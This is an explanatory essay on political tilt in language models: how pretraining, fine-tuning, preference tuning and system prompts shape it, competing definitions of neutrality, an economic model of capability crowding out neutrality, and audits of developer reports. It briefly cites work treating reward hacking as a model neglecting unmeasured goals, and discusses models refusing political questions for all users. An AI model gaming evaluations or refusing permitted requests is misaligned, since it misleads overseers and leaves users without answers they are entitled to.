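# Capability optimisation and value neutrality in language model development

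## How a language model is trained, tested and given its political tilt

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Their developers compete on capability, meaning how well a model does tasks with a checkable or widely agreed standard of success, such as mathematics, programming or factual questions. The same models also answer questions about taxes, immigration and abortion. Their answers can show a political tilt, which is a consistent lean towards one side in the positions they state, how they frame an issue or how readily they help. Value neutrality is the aim of not favouring one side of a contested moral or political question.

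A model can acquire a political tilt that nobody intended. Building a model involves many decisions, most of them technical, and a decision about mathematics or spam can change what the model writes about politics.

### From web pages to an assistant

Outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful exception, because its developers publish their data and code along with the models. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), records decisions made at almost every stage of development.

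Developers begin by collecting text and discarding most of it. The Olmo developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed spam, adult sites, duplicates and anything not in English, which left 9.7 billion. A program then sorted these into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", and gave each document a quality score. To decide how much of each topic to use, the developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each one predicted the right answers to test questions, and calculated which mixture should do best on average. Choosing the mixture for ability shifted it heavily towards science, mathematics and software, and also set the share of political text, more or less as a by-product.

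The quality score is a more likely source of tilt. The Olmo developers trained their scoring program on examples of good text that included answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and people's conversations with chatbots. If such writing leans one way politically, the text that passes the filter may too. Filtering directly for political content would also be difficult. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text that describes a country's tax system. Readers may take it as plain information, but a very slight change makes it a text about the system's inefficiencies, and therefore political.

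The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token a little more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes this as reducing how "surprised" the model is by the text. For example, whether "help" or "hurt" becomes more probable after "Raising the minimum wage will" depends largely on which of them more often follows such words in the collected documents.

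The pretraining choices that most affect a model's ability are its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Repeating some documents in that text may affect the model's political tilt. The Olmo developers allowed documents with the best quality scores to appear up to seven times, so any political lean in those documents would also be repeated up to seven times.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given the line "Write an essay on raising the minimum wage", a base model might well produce a list of further essay topics, as if the line came from an exam paper. Post-training is everything done to turn the base model into an assistant.

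Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with the answers it should give. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on much more selective text. The Olmo developers used about 2.3 million examples for their reasoning model. Roughly a third came from a single mathematics collection, a choice that shapes the model's abilities. They took many of the answers to everyday chat requests from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and then removed examples whose reasoning showed an excess of "Chinese political values". That filter, the only one on their list that mentions politics, is an unusually open choice about the model's political tilt.

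Example answers teach a model how to respond but not which of two decent answers is better, so developers teach that through preference tuning. In the older version, people (or another model) compare answers to the same request, and the developer uses their judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like an answer. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the reward model and trains the main model directly on the compared pairs.

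Developers can choose pairs of answers to improve a model's ability. The Olmo developers took each preferred answer from a large model and each rejected answer from a much smaller one, so that the pairs differed mainly in quality of reasoning. Political tilt can enter through the people who judge the answers and the instructions they receive. If most of the judges favour a higher minimum wage and nobody has asked them to set that view aside, essays in favour will probably win more comparisons than they should, and the model will become more likely to write such essays.

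A program can check the answers to some tasks, so no one needs to judge them. In the last training stage of Olmo 3, a mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. No program can check an essay on the minimum wage this way. For general chat, the Olmo developers also used a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers. This judge may have its own political tilt.

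Finally, the developer builds the model into a product and writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. The developer might use it to instruct the model to search for recent facts, which affects ability, or not to share opinions on contested political questions, which affects tilt. Rewriting a system prompt requires no new training, so it is the cheapest way to change the model's behaviour, and outsiders may not notice the change.

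### Benchmarks, leaderboards and their readers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether the person who maintains the project would accept the change. A leaderboard ranks models by their results on one or more benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently of their developers, combines nine benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", in which office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. Neither these nine benchmarks nor the further tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's list of methods, measure even-handedness, the equal treatment of matching requests from opposing political sides. Some public rankings do cover social harms. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a paper about leaderboards, mentions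 HELM-Safety, which covers violence, fraud, discrimination and harassment.

LMArena, another well-known leaderboard, uses votes instead of fixed answers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor picks the better response before the site reveals their names. The site turns the votes into ratings using chess's Elo system. These ratings measure more than capability, because a visitor can vote against a well-written essay if they dislike its politics. The leaderboard could therefore reward neutrality, or it could reward agreement with whoever votes.

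Buyers are one audience for the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* invites visitors to "choose the best model and provider for your use case". A high rank also seems to make a company more valuable to investors. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, reached a record high the next day, as Richardson reported in *Google roars back* for The Nightly. According to the investor site MarketBeat, many of the analysts who then raised their ratings of the company pointed to Gemini 3's first places in benchmarks for mathematics, coding and science. The scores were not the only factor, since Fortune (2025) also credited the company's deals to supply AI chips.

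First place on a leaderboard can count for more than it should. In October 2026 the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index scored 58 and 57. When several models are about equally good, the one that comes first has usually had some luck with the questions, so its score overstates its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns companies against choosing a model by raw rank (SOTA is short for "state of the art").

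Among those who read test scores, the developers themselves probably have the most influence on the models. The Olmo team used the scores to choose its web text, its fine-tuning examples and which versions of the model to keep. A quality that no benchmark measures doesn't affect such decisions unless somebody raises it separately.

### Four ways an answer can lean

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short essay on raising the minimum wage. Supporters usually stress the incomes of low-paid workers, and opponents stress lost jobs and higher prices. The essay can favour one side in at least four ways.

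The most obvious form of political tilt is a stated opinion. For example, an essay might say, as the model's own view, that the minimum wage should go up, although the user did not ask for its opinion.

A selective choice of facts is harder to notice. Every sentence in the essay may be true, even if the essay cites only research that found higher earnings and omits research that found fewer jobs. A reader would have to know the omitted research to notice. People also disagree about how much space each side should get, because they define neutrality differently.

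Loaded wording can tilt an essay even when its facts are complete. The phrases "starvation wages" and "job-killing mandate" each presuppose one side's conclusion. Wording can also flatter or belittle the user, for example by echoing an angry question in still angrier terms or by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.

Another form of tilt is refusing requests from one side only. One user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a rise and gets it, while another asks for one against and gets an apology, or a weak essay surrounded by warnings. Neither user can detect the tilt alone, since each sees a single answer. To find it, a tester needs paired prompts, which are identical except for the political side.

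These four forms closely follow the five in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which treats escalating the user's language and dismissing the user's viewpoint as separate faults. OpenAI also counts any unjustified refusal of a political request as bias. A model that refused to write about the minimum wage for any user would score badly on that measure without leaning either way.

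The four forms may need different remedies. A line in the system prompt can plausibly stop a model from stating opinions, but it may not correct the model's choice of facts, which depends on what the model learned from its training text.

### Crowding out and technical trade-off

Two claims that connect capability with neutrality are easy to confuse. The first, crowding out, is that developers give neutrality too little staff, testing time or thought because the market rewards capability more. The second, a technical trade-off, is that the same change that makes a model more capable also makes it less neutral, or the reverse, regardless of the developer's effort.

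Crowding out can occur alone, as in this invented example. Six weeks before a release, two engineers at a company plan to test its model with paired prompts on 200 political topics and to correct any lean with a few thousand balanced examples. The correction would not reduce the model's performance in coding or mathematics. Then a competitor takes first place on a leaderboard, and the managers reassign both engineers to improving the model's coding. The company releases the model with a political lean that three more weeks of work would have removed.

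A second hypothetical company has no rivals, no deadline and a large team devoted to neutrality. The team trains the model to give the opposing view whenever it makes a claim. The model's essays on the minimum wage improve, but it also starts to offer opposing views on settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, and its score on factual questions falls. The team tries every other method it can think of, and each one that reduces the political lean also lowers the score. In this case, the remaining lean is not due to neglect, and more money would not remove it without lowering the score.

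A simple model of competition makes the difference more exact. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, describe developers who divide their spending among several abilities in order to beat their rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Slightly simplified, each developer tries to maximise

payoff = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … − cost of all spending

Here p₁ is the developer's average chance of beating a rival in the first category, say coding, and w₁ is the weight that category carries in the overall result. The production function describes how spending turns into ability. Raman and colleagues had categories such as mathematics, coding and science in mind, but one can add neutrality. Crowding out then comes from the weights. If neutrality has a weight of zero, spending on it adds to the cost without improving the overall result, unless it happens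 to improve some other category. A technical trade-off would come from the production function, meaning that the developer could not raise neutrality without lowering coding, however it divided its budget and however large that budget was. Crowding out and a technical trade-off can occur separately or together.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A buyer or a government can counter crowding out by changing the developer's priorities, for instance by asking for a neutrality score before signing a contract. If there is a technical trade-off, that request would only force the developer to choose which quality to give up. Crowding out may be a problem even if no trade-off exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training. A developer would naturally work on even-handedness at that stage too, so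 the two aims probably compete for some of the same people and machines.

Evidence about whether capability work crowds out work on neutrality has to come mostly from what companies test and publish, what their employees tell interviewers, and what happened when a release or a purchasing rule put them under pressure. A lack of published tests is weak evidence, since a company may run tests that it never publishes. Studies of users are also relevant, because customers who cannot see a political tilt are unlikely to reward a company for removing it.

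The best evidence for a technical trade-off is a controlled experiment in which researchers change one thing about a model, then measure both its capability and its neutrality. Comparisons between small and large models are less conclusive because such models usually differ in more than size. Studies of training data can show where a tilt may come from, but not how removing it would affect capability. Audits of released models can establish that a tilt exists but not its cause, which could be crowding out, a trade-off, both, or the developer's intent.

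If a method makes a model more even-handed without lowering its scores, the trade-off is avoidable, at least for that model and those tests. But even a good experiment in which scores fall does not rule out a better method.

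## Arguments about whether a model can be neutral and why competition might neglect it

Anyone who wants to measure the trade-offs of neutrality must first define it. Researchers and companies use at least four conflicting definitions, so the same essay on the minimum wage can be neutral under one but not under another.

### Refusal, equal treatment and public opinion

A model can avoid taking sides by refusing to answer. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and two of them, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly refused to respond. A model that refuses both sides is hard to accuse of bias, but the user learns nothing. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, add that refusal can do harm, for example when members of a minority group are trying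 to learn their rights.

They also describe a milder form, avoidance, in which the model says something related without answering. Asked how much of a budget should go to schools, it might give the ages of the pupils. Avoidance can still favour one answer, because if the model states that schools currently get 30%, some readers will take that as its recommendation.

Another definition, which Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, requires a model to treat paired prompts equally. In their example, a model that is asked how it feels about Trump and then about Obama should express a similar sentiment both times. Testers can compare the two answers without deciding what a correct answer would be. However, a model that writes a glowing, one-sided essay for any side on request would also pass. Some requests also have no obvious counterpart. A request to defend a $15 minimum wage could be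 paired with a request to defend the present minimum, or with one to defend having none.

A model could aim for neutrality by matching the spread of public opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this distributional pluralism, meaning that across many conversations the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared nine early models' answers to opinion surveys with those of the US public. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change.

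Surveys give testers a measurable target, but it is not clear why matching public opinion should count as neutral. If 70% of a country favours a higher minimum wage, a model that matches the survey argues for it in 70% of conversations and against it in the rest, so each user still gets a one-sided answer. The target also differs between countries. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* offers an alternative, Overton pluralism, in which a single answer includes every reasonable view. That leaves open which views are reasonable and how well the model should argue for each.

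### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, defines neutrality as maximum equal approval. Under this definition, the best answer to a contested question is the one that as many people as possible on each side accept as fair to their view, with the same level of approval on both sides. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral model is one that never changes anybody's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

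Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a rule with two steps. First, discard any answer if another one pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then, from those, choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Here is the rule applied to three invented answers:

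| Answer | Approval, side 1 | Approval, side 2 | On the frontier? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Yes | 40 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | Yes | 0 |
| C | 30% | 30% | No, both sides prefer B | 0 |

The first step removes C, and the second ranks B above A. Both steps are necessary. If only the gap counted, B and C would tie, and a model that every side disliked equally could count as neutral. If only average approval counted, A and B would tie at 60%, assuming the sides are the same size.

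The rule can also give up a large gain in approval on one side to avoid a small loss on the other. Suppose a fourth answer, D, wins approval from 90% of one side and 59% of the other. B still wins, because both sides approve of it equally and no answer beats it on both sides. Yet D would please 30 more people in every hundred on one side and lose only one in every hundred on the other. Stray and colleagues accept that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

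They tested the definition on 7,434 Americans, who rated AI answers on 20 issues such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. Approval scores ran from 0 to 1. The results resemble the invented table. Ordinary answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 were like A, averaging 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Those from xAI's Grok 4.1 were like C, averaging 0.61 and 0.60, which is nearly equal but lower than they could have been. The closest to B were answers that GPT 5.4 wrote when told to give each side a short paragraph and acknowledge reasonable disagreement. They averaged 0.69 and 0.68, and the rule selected them on 12 of the 20 issues.

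People do prefer answers that argue their own side, which scored about 0.75 for approval. Approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average, but on abortion it was 26% lower among conservatives. Some participants objected to seeing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin."

The definition requires someone to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding this by how many people hold a view rather than by judging the view itself. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should get one. A view held by 10% of people would have no guaranteed place in that answer.

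Another objection comes from critics of formal equality, who argue that treating a strong group and a weak one alike preserves the strong group's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker group is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would. That is true of many minorities, but in a dispute over the minimum wage, employers are the smaller group and not the weaker one.

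### False balance

Giving two sides equal space when the evidence is unequal misleads readers, a problem called false balance. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often starts from a journalist's honest wish to let readers decide, which suits opinions but not checkable facts. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and concluded that the papers' habit of balanced reporting had helped to pull public discussion away from the science.

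Readers find it hard to correct for false balance even when they have the numbers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people a full count of expert opinion on several questions. On whether a carbon tax would be an efficient way to cut emissions, 93 experts agreed, five were uncertain and two disagreed (*Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*). Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling near-unanimity from real division. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that those who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe the experts agreed.

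A carbon tax, also one of the 20 issues in the study by Stray and colleagues, shows why it is awkward to apply a single rule to a whole answer. Economists nearly agree that the tax would cut emissions efficiently, but whether a country should accept higher fuel prices for the sake of the climate is a question of values. A model that writes one paragraph for the tax and one against may be fair about the values but misleading about the evidence if the second paragraph disputes the economics.

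Stray and colleagues expect approval ratings to discourage false balance, because people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side. Koehler's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. His participants saw the correct count and still got the wrong impression, so they might well have approved of a falsely balanced answer. The question remains open because the 2026 study covered only questions of value, although Stray had planned to include factual questions in an earlier research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025).

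*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, sometimes adding that the user doubted the science. None of the models moved towards false balance in single exchanges. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, used roughly three times as much language asserting the consensus. But it rebutted vaccine myths a little less firmly when the user sounded doubtful. Much larger models may behave differently.

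A model can also give a balanced answer when its developer would prefer a direct one. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions based on the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged that they should get a plain answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. An experiment can't establish whether that is false balance, because human rights are a matter of values and someone has to decide which values are open to debate.

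### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that such decisions are unavoidable, and that complete political neutrality is therefore impossible. Even a model that responds to every view with tolerance and civility has endorsed those values, which not every political movement accepts. Taking a middle position isn't neutral either, since a moderate view on the minimum wage is still a view. Silence also isn't neutral, because doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Testers could not confirm perfect neutrality from a model's effects or its developer's intentions, because they cannot foresee all the effects or observe the intentions.

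Fisher and colleagues add practical obstacles to neutrality. Training text and human raters can introduce bias. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

They don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it:

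- In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views, or give a biased answer and label it as biased.
- Across all its answers, it can treat everyone the same, reflect each user's own leanings, or come with a published account of its bias. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for this purpose.
- Across the whole market, a variety of openly biased models can balance one another, as newspapers do in some countries.

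Fisher and colleagues assess the eight methods for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and find that none provides all five. Treating everyone the same comes closest, but it leaves users with little control. A model that reflects each user's leanings gives them a lot of control but may confirm what they already believe. Balancing political leanings across the market would require more variety among models than existed in 2025, when most leaned liberal.

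The argument refutes any promise of a model with no political tilt. It is much weaker as an excuse for a particular tilt, because an essay that gives both sides' best evidence is still closer to neutral than one that omits half of it. Most of the argument is also unrelated to capability, since moderation is a political position however good the model is at mathematics. The exception is that if sources on one side are less reliable, a developer who insists on equal numbers of documents from each side may have to train the model on worse information. A developer could avoid this technical trade-off by balancing the quality of arguments instead of the number of documents.

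### The argument that aligned models must lean left

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes a more specific claim. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, usually to be helpful, harmless and honest. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. In practice, a harmless model avoids hate speech, harassment, discrimination and exclusion. These aims express concern for harm and fairness, the moral values that liberals stress most.
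3. An honest model follows the best evidence and expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of the effectiveness of vaccines is more common on the far right, so an honest model contradicts that side more often.
4. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and developers' guidelines leave these out.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and a developer who removes the lean makes the model less harmless or less honest.

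If Hagendorff is right, there is a technical trade-off, mainly between neutrality and alignment but partly between neutrality and capability, because getting facts right is a capability. As evidence, Hagendorff cites an experiment in which training for truthfulness increased left-leaning bias.

The premise about harmlessness is the easiest to challenge. People on both sides of most disputes believe they are preventing harm. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills someone, and opponents of a higher minimum wage point to workers who would lose their jobs. A model that counts only the harms liberals worry about is not neutral. Hagendorff also cites research that links left-led governments with lower inequality, better public health and lower military spending. But those findings will persuade only readers who already care more about such outcomes than about, say, low taxes or a strong army.

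Hagendorff acknowledges that conservative values are missing from current guidelines. This weakens the claim that the lean is inevitable, because developers wrote the guidelines and could add respect for tradition or authority to them. The lean would then come from what developers chose to include, and a model could be harmless and honest under a different list of values.

Honesty settles too few political questions to support the argument. Evidence alone cannot show whether parents should receive school vouchers, for example. The facts also sometimes favour conservatives. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled that the constitution protects hate speech, and Stray and colleagues found that most models' ordinary answers on whether it should were more popular with the conservative side. If training for harmlessness always produced a left lean, one would expect that lean to be clearest on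 hate speech. Approval is an indirect measure of a lean, but Hagendorff also concedes that models lean left on some topics and right on others.

The same study contains a more direct counterexample. GPT 5.4's ordinary answers scored 0.12 higher with liberals than with conservatives. When the researchers instructed the model to give each side a paragraph, the difference fell to 0.01. The model's training had not changed, so that training did not make a lean unavoidable, at least on questions of value.

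Researchers also disagree about what causes the lean. Hagendorff attributes it to post-training, as the argument requires. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) considers the training data a likely cause, because so much online text comes from Western societies with progressive views. Rettenberger, whose team put a German voting quiz to several models, suggested to Communications of the ACM that developers train models to be uncontroversial and that right-leaning views are often more contentious. The models' leanings also differed between German and English, which would be odd if they came only from a fixed idea of harmlessness. Without experiments that separate the training stages, all of these explanations are only plausible guesses.

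A narrower version of Hagendorff's argument still holds. When the evidence on a factual question is clear and one party rejects it more often, an honest model will disagree with that party more often. A developer could even out the disagreements only by introducing false balance.

### Values inside benchmarks

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that both involve value judgements. "Intelligent" is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that it both describes a person's abilities and praises them. Anyone who designs an intelligence test therefore has to decide which abilities deserve praise. So does anyone who designs an AI benchmark, even in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

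Values enter first through the choice of tasks. SuperGLUE, an older benchmark, averages eight language tasks into one score for "general-purpose language understanding". Its designers made a judgment in choosing those tasks, but presented it as a technical matter. HELM, a later benchmark, included the detection of toxic language and reported several measures side by side, so that accuracy would not automatically take priority over everything else. Its developers openly described their selection as a judgment about what matters to society.

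Designers must also decide what a good score should predict. A test of toxic language might reflect how Americans use words or how people in several countries use them, but it cannot reflect every culture equally well. Benchmarks then influence what researchers build, because money and staff go to the kinds of model that score well. Those models improve, which makes the benchmark look like an even better guide to progress. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare this with schools that give more resources to children with high IQ scores and then find that the scores predict success.

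The argument is about how much weight an index gives to each quality it measures. It doesn't imply that a mathematics benchmark leans left or right, since a correct proof is correct for everyone. Artificial Analysis gives even-handedness no weight in its index. That choice may be sensible for a firm that advises software buyers, but developers who compete for first place are still ranked by it.

### Why competition might neglect neutrality

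Economists have a standard model of what happens when someone rewards only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a "principal" pays an "agent" to do several things, only some of which the principal can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

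Another example is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. Suppose the builder's pay is

pay = fixed wage + (bonus rate × measured punctuality)

If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality but not for care, and both are equally tiring, any bonus, however small, moves all of the builder's attention to punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so a builder on a fixed wage is happy to divide that time as the owner wishes. They prove that if the job is worthless without care, the owner does best to offer no bonus at all, even though the owner can measure punctuality clearly.

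*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a result about workers and firms to AI. It treats the model as the agent, which neglects whatever its evaluators don't measure. The same result can help explain why work on capability crowds out work on neutrality, if the company is treated as the agent and its customers and investors as the principals. Leaderboards measure coding, but few buyers can measure neutrality, so the company may neglect it.

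An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. A company has six months of staff time before a release. The table gives the value to users, in millions of dollars, of each successive month spent on coding or on neutrality:

| | 1st month | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Neutrality | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

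Users would benefit most from four months of work on coding and two on neutrality, worth $34 million and $14 million to them, or $48 million in total. But suppose they pay only for the coding ability they can see on a leaderboard. The company would then earn $34 million from that plan but $42 million from six months of coding, so it spends nothing on neutrality. Users get $6 million less value as a result. The example involves no technical trade-off, because work on coding never makes the model less neutral.

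Small rewards for neutrality may achieve nothing. If buyers pay for a third of its value, the first month of neutrality work brings in about $2.7 million, less than the $3 million from the sixth month of coding. If they pay for half, that first month brings in $4 million, so the company does one month of neutrality work. A second month becomes worthwhile only when buyers pay for more than five-sixths of its value.

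A market may be harder to correct than the builder's contract. A homeowner who wants care as well as punctuality can drop the bonus for finishing on time, but no single customer or investor can stop the market from rewarding high benchmark scores.

The argument fails under several conditions, some of which Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss. It fails if the same work serves both aims. If training a model to report research accurately improves its score on factual questions and also makes its choice of facts less selective, rewarding accuracy helps neutrality too. It also fails if the company can separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and a developer could set up a neutrality team whose pay does not depend on benchmarks. This protects neutrality only as long as managers do not interfere with the team before a release.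 Finally, the argument assumes that attention is scarce. A company that can readily hire more engineers need not move any from coding to neutrality, although it would still need a reason to pay the new ones.

The argument fails if buyers or the law reward neutrality enough, and there are signs that they might. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that users perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that more users trusted the answers after a small change made them more neutral. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study liked balanced answers almost as much as partisan ones. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. According to Stray and colleagues, companies responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests.

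Such rewards can also lead companies to neglect the parts of neutrality that a test doesn't measure. If a test counts only refusals and stated opinions, a company has little reason to correct a model's selective choice of facts, because doing so takes more work and doesn't affect the score. The Fairness Doctrine, an earlier attempt to require balance, obliged US stations from 1949 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe that broadcasters often responded by avoiding controversial topics. The equivalent for a language model would be to refuse political questions from everyone.

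## What developers measure and publish about social effects

If competition over capability crowds out attention to social effects, developers' documents should contain many results for coding and mathematics and few for stereotypes, privacy or political tilt. Researchers have looked for this pattern in conference papers, the reports developers publish with new models, and lists of benchmark results. They mostly found it, but none of their counts covers party politics directly, and some of the gaps have causes other than competition.

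### Research papers before ChatGPT

Researchers judged models mainly by their scores long before chatbots became a business. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that a sentence treated as desirable. For example, a sentence claiming that a new method "outperforms" older ones counted towards performance. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights to look for, and added other values as they found them.

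"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" found few references to user rights or ethical principles in 100 highly cited machine learning papers. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

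The team also graded how each paper justified its topic. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% explained the connection to some extent, and 4% argued for it rigorously. Only two papers mentioned that the work could do harm, and only one of those discussed it. Papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images were among those that didn't mention harm.

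These labels involve judgement. Two readers of the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it expressed, though they agreed better on whether it discussed social need or harm. Leaving out harm also matters more in some papers than in others. One paper in the sample describes a faster way to do a standard vector calculation, and it is hard to think of any harm its authors should have discussed.

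The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. But commercial pressure can't be the main reason that papers didn't mention harm. Only two papers in the whole sample mentioned it, so nearly all the earlier papers must have left it out too, and most of those had no company author. Academic researchers were also competing, for places at conferences whose reviewers often expected a record score.

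Later evidence suggests that these priorities have lasted. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision still stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. However, word lists are a crude method, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic methods favour the values that are easiest to spot.

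NeurIPS now asks authors, in a checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), whether their paper discusses both its positive and negative effects on society. Authors can answer that there are none, but they have to explain why. The checklist's examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance and unfair decisions about particular groups, but not political bias.

### What developers publish with a new model

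Conference papers are only indirect evidence about products. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a description of the model with test results, called a "model card" or "system card". *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers 186 of these first-party (developer-written) reports and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties such as university researchers.

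They scored the reports on seven kinds of social effect, using a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that the report contains nothing on the subject.
- 1 means a vague statement, such as "We check for X".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly.

For environmental impact and financial cost, a developer could also earn a 1 by publishing technical details, such as chip type and training time, that others could use to estimate them. Sixteen people did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item separately, they agreed 85% of the time.

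Most release reports scored 0 on most subjects:

| Subject | What it covers | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Stereotypes and harmful associations | 67% |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, cultural offence | 50% |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data | 83% |
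| Financial cost | The expense of training and running the model | 54% |
| Labour | Conditions of data workers and content moderators | 92% |

The study's list does not include political tilt. "Bias" there mostly means stereotypes about social groups, and a model could pass every test for those and still write better essays for one party than for the other. The study is therefore evidence about political neutrality only by analogy. Tests for stereotypes have existed for years, yet two-thirds of the release reports contain no results from them. It would be a little surprising if the same developers had taken more care over political tilt, unless customers or governments were pressing them to.

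Third parties reported in far more detail than developers, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues collected their sources. They found third-party studies by searching for words such as "stereotype" and "carbon", so a study of stereotypes got a score for bias and no zeros for the subjects it left out. Developers got a score for all seven subjects, including those they ignored.

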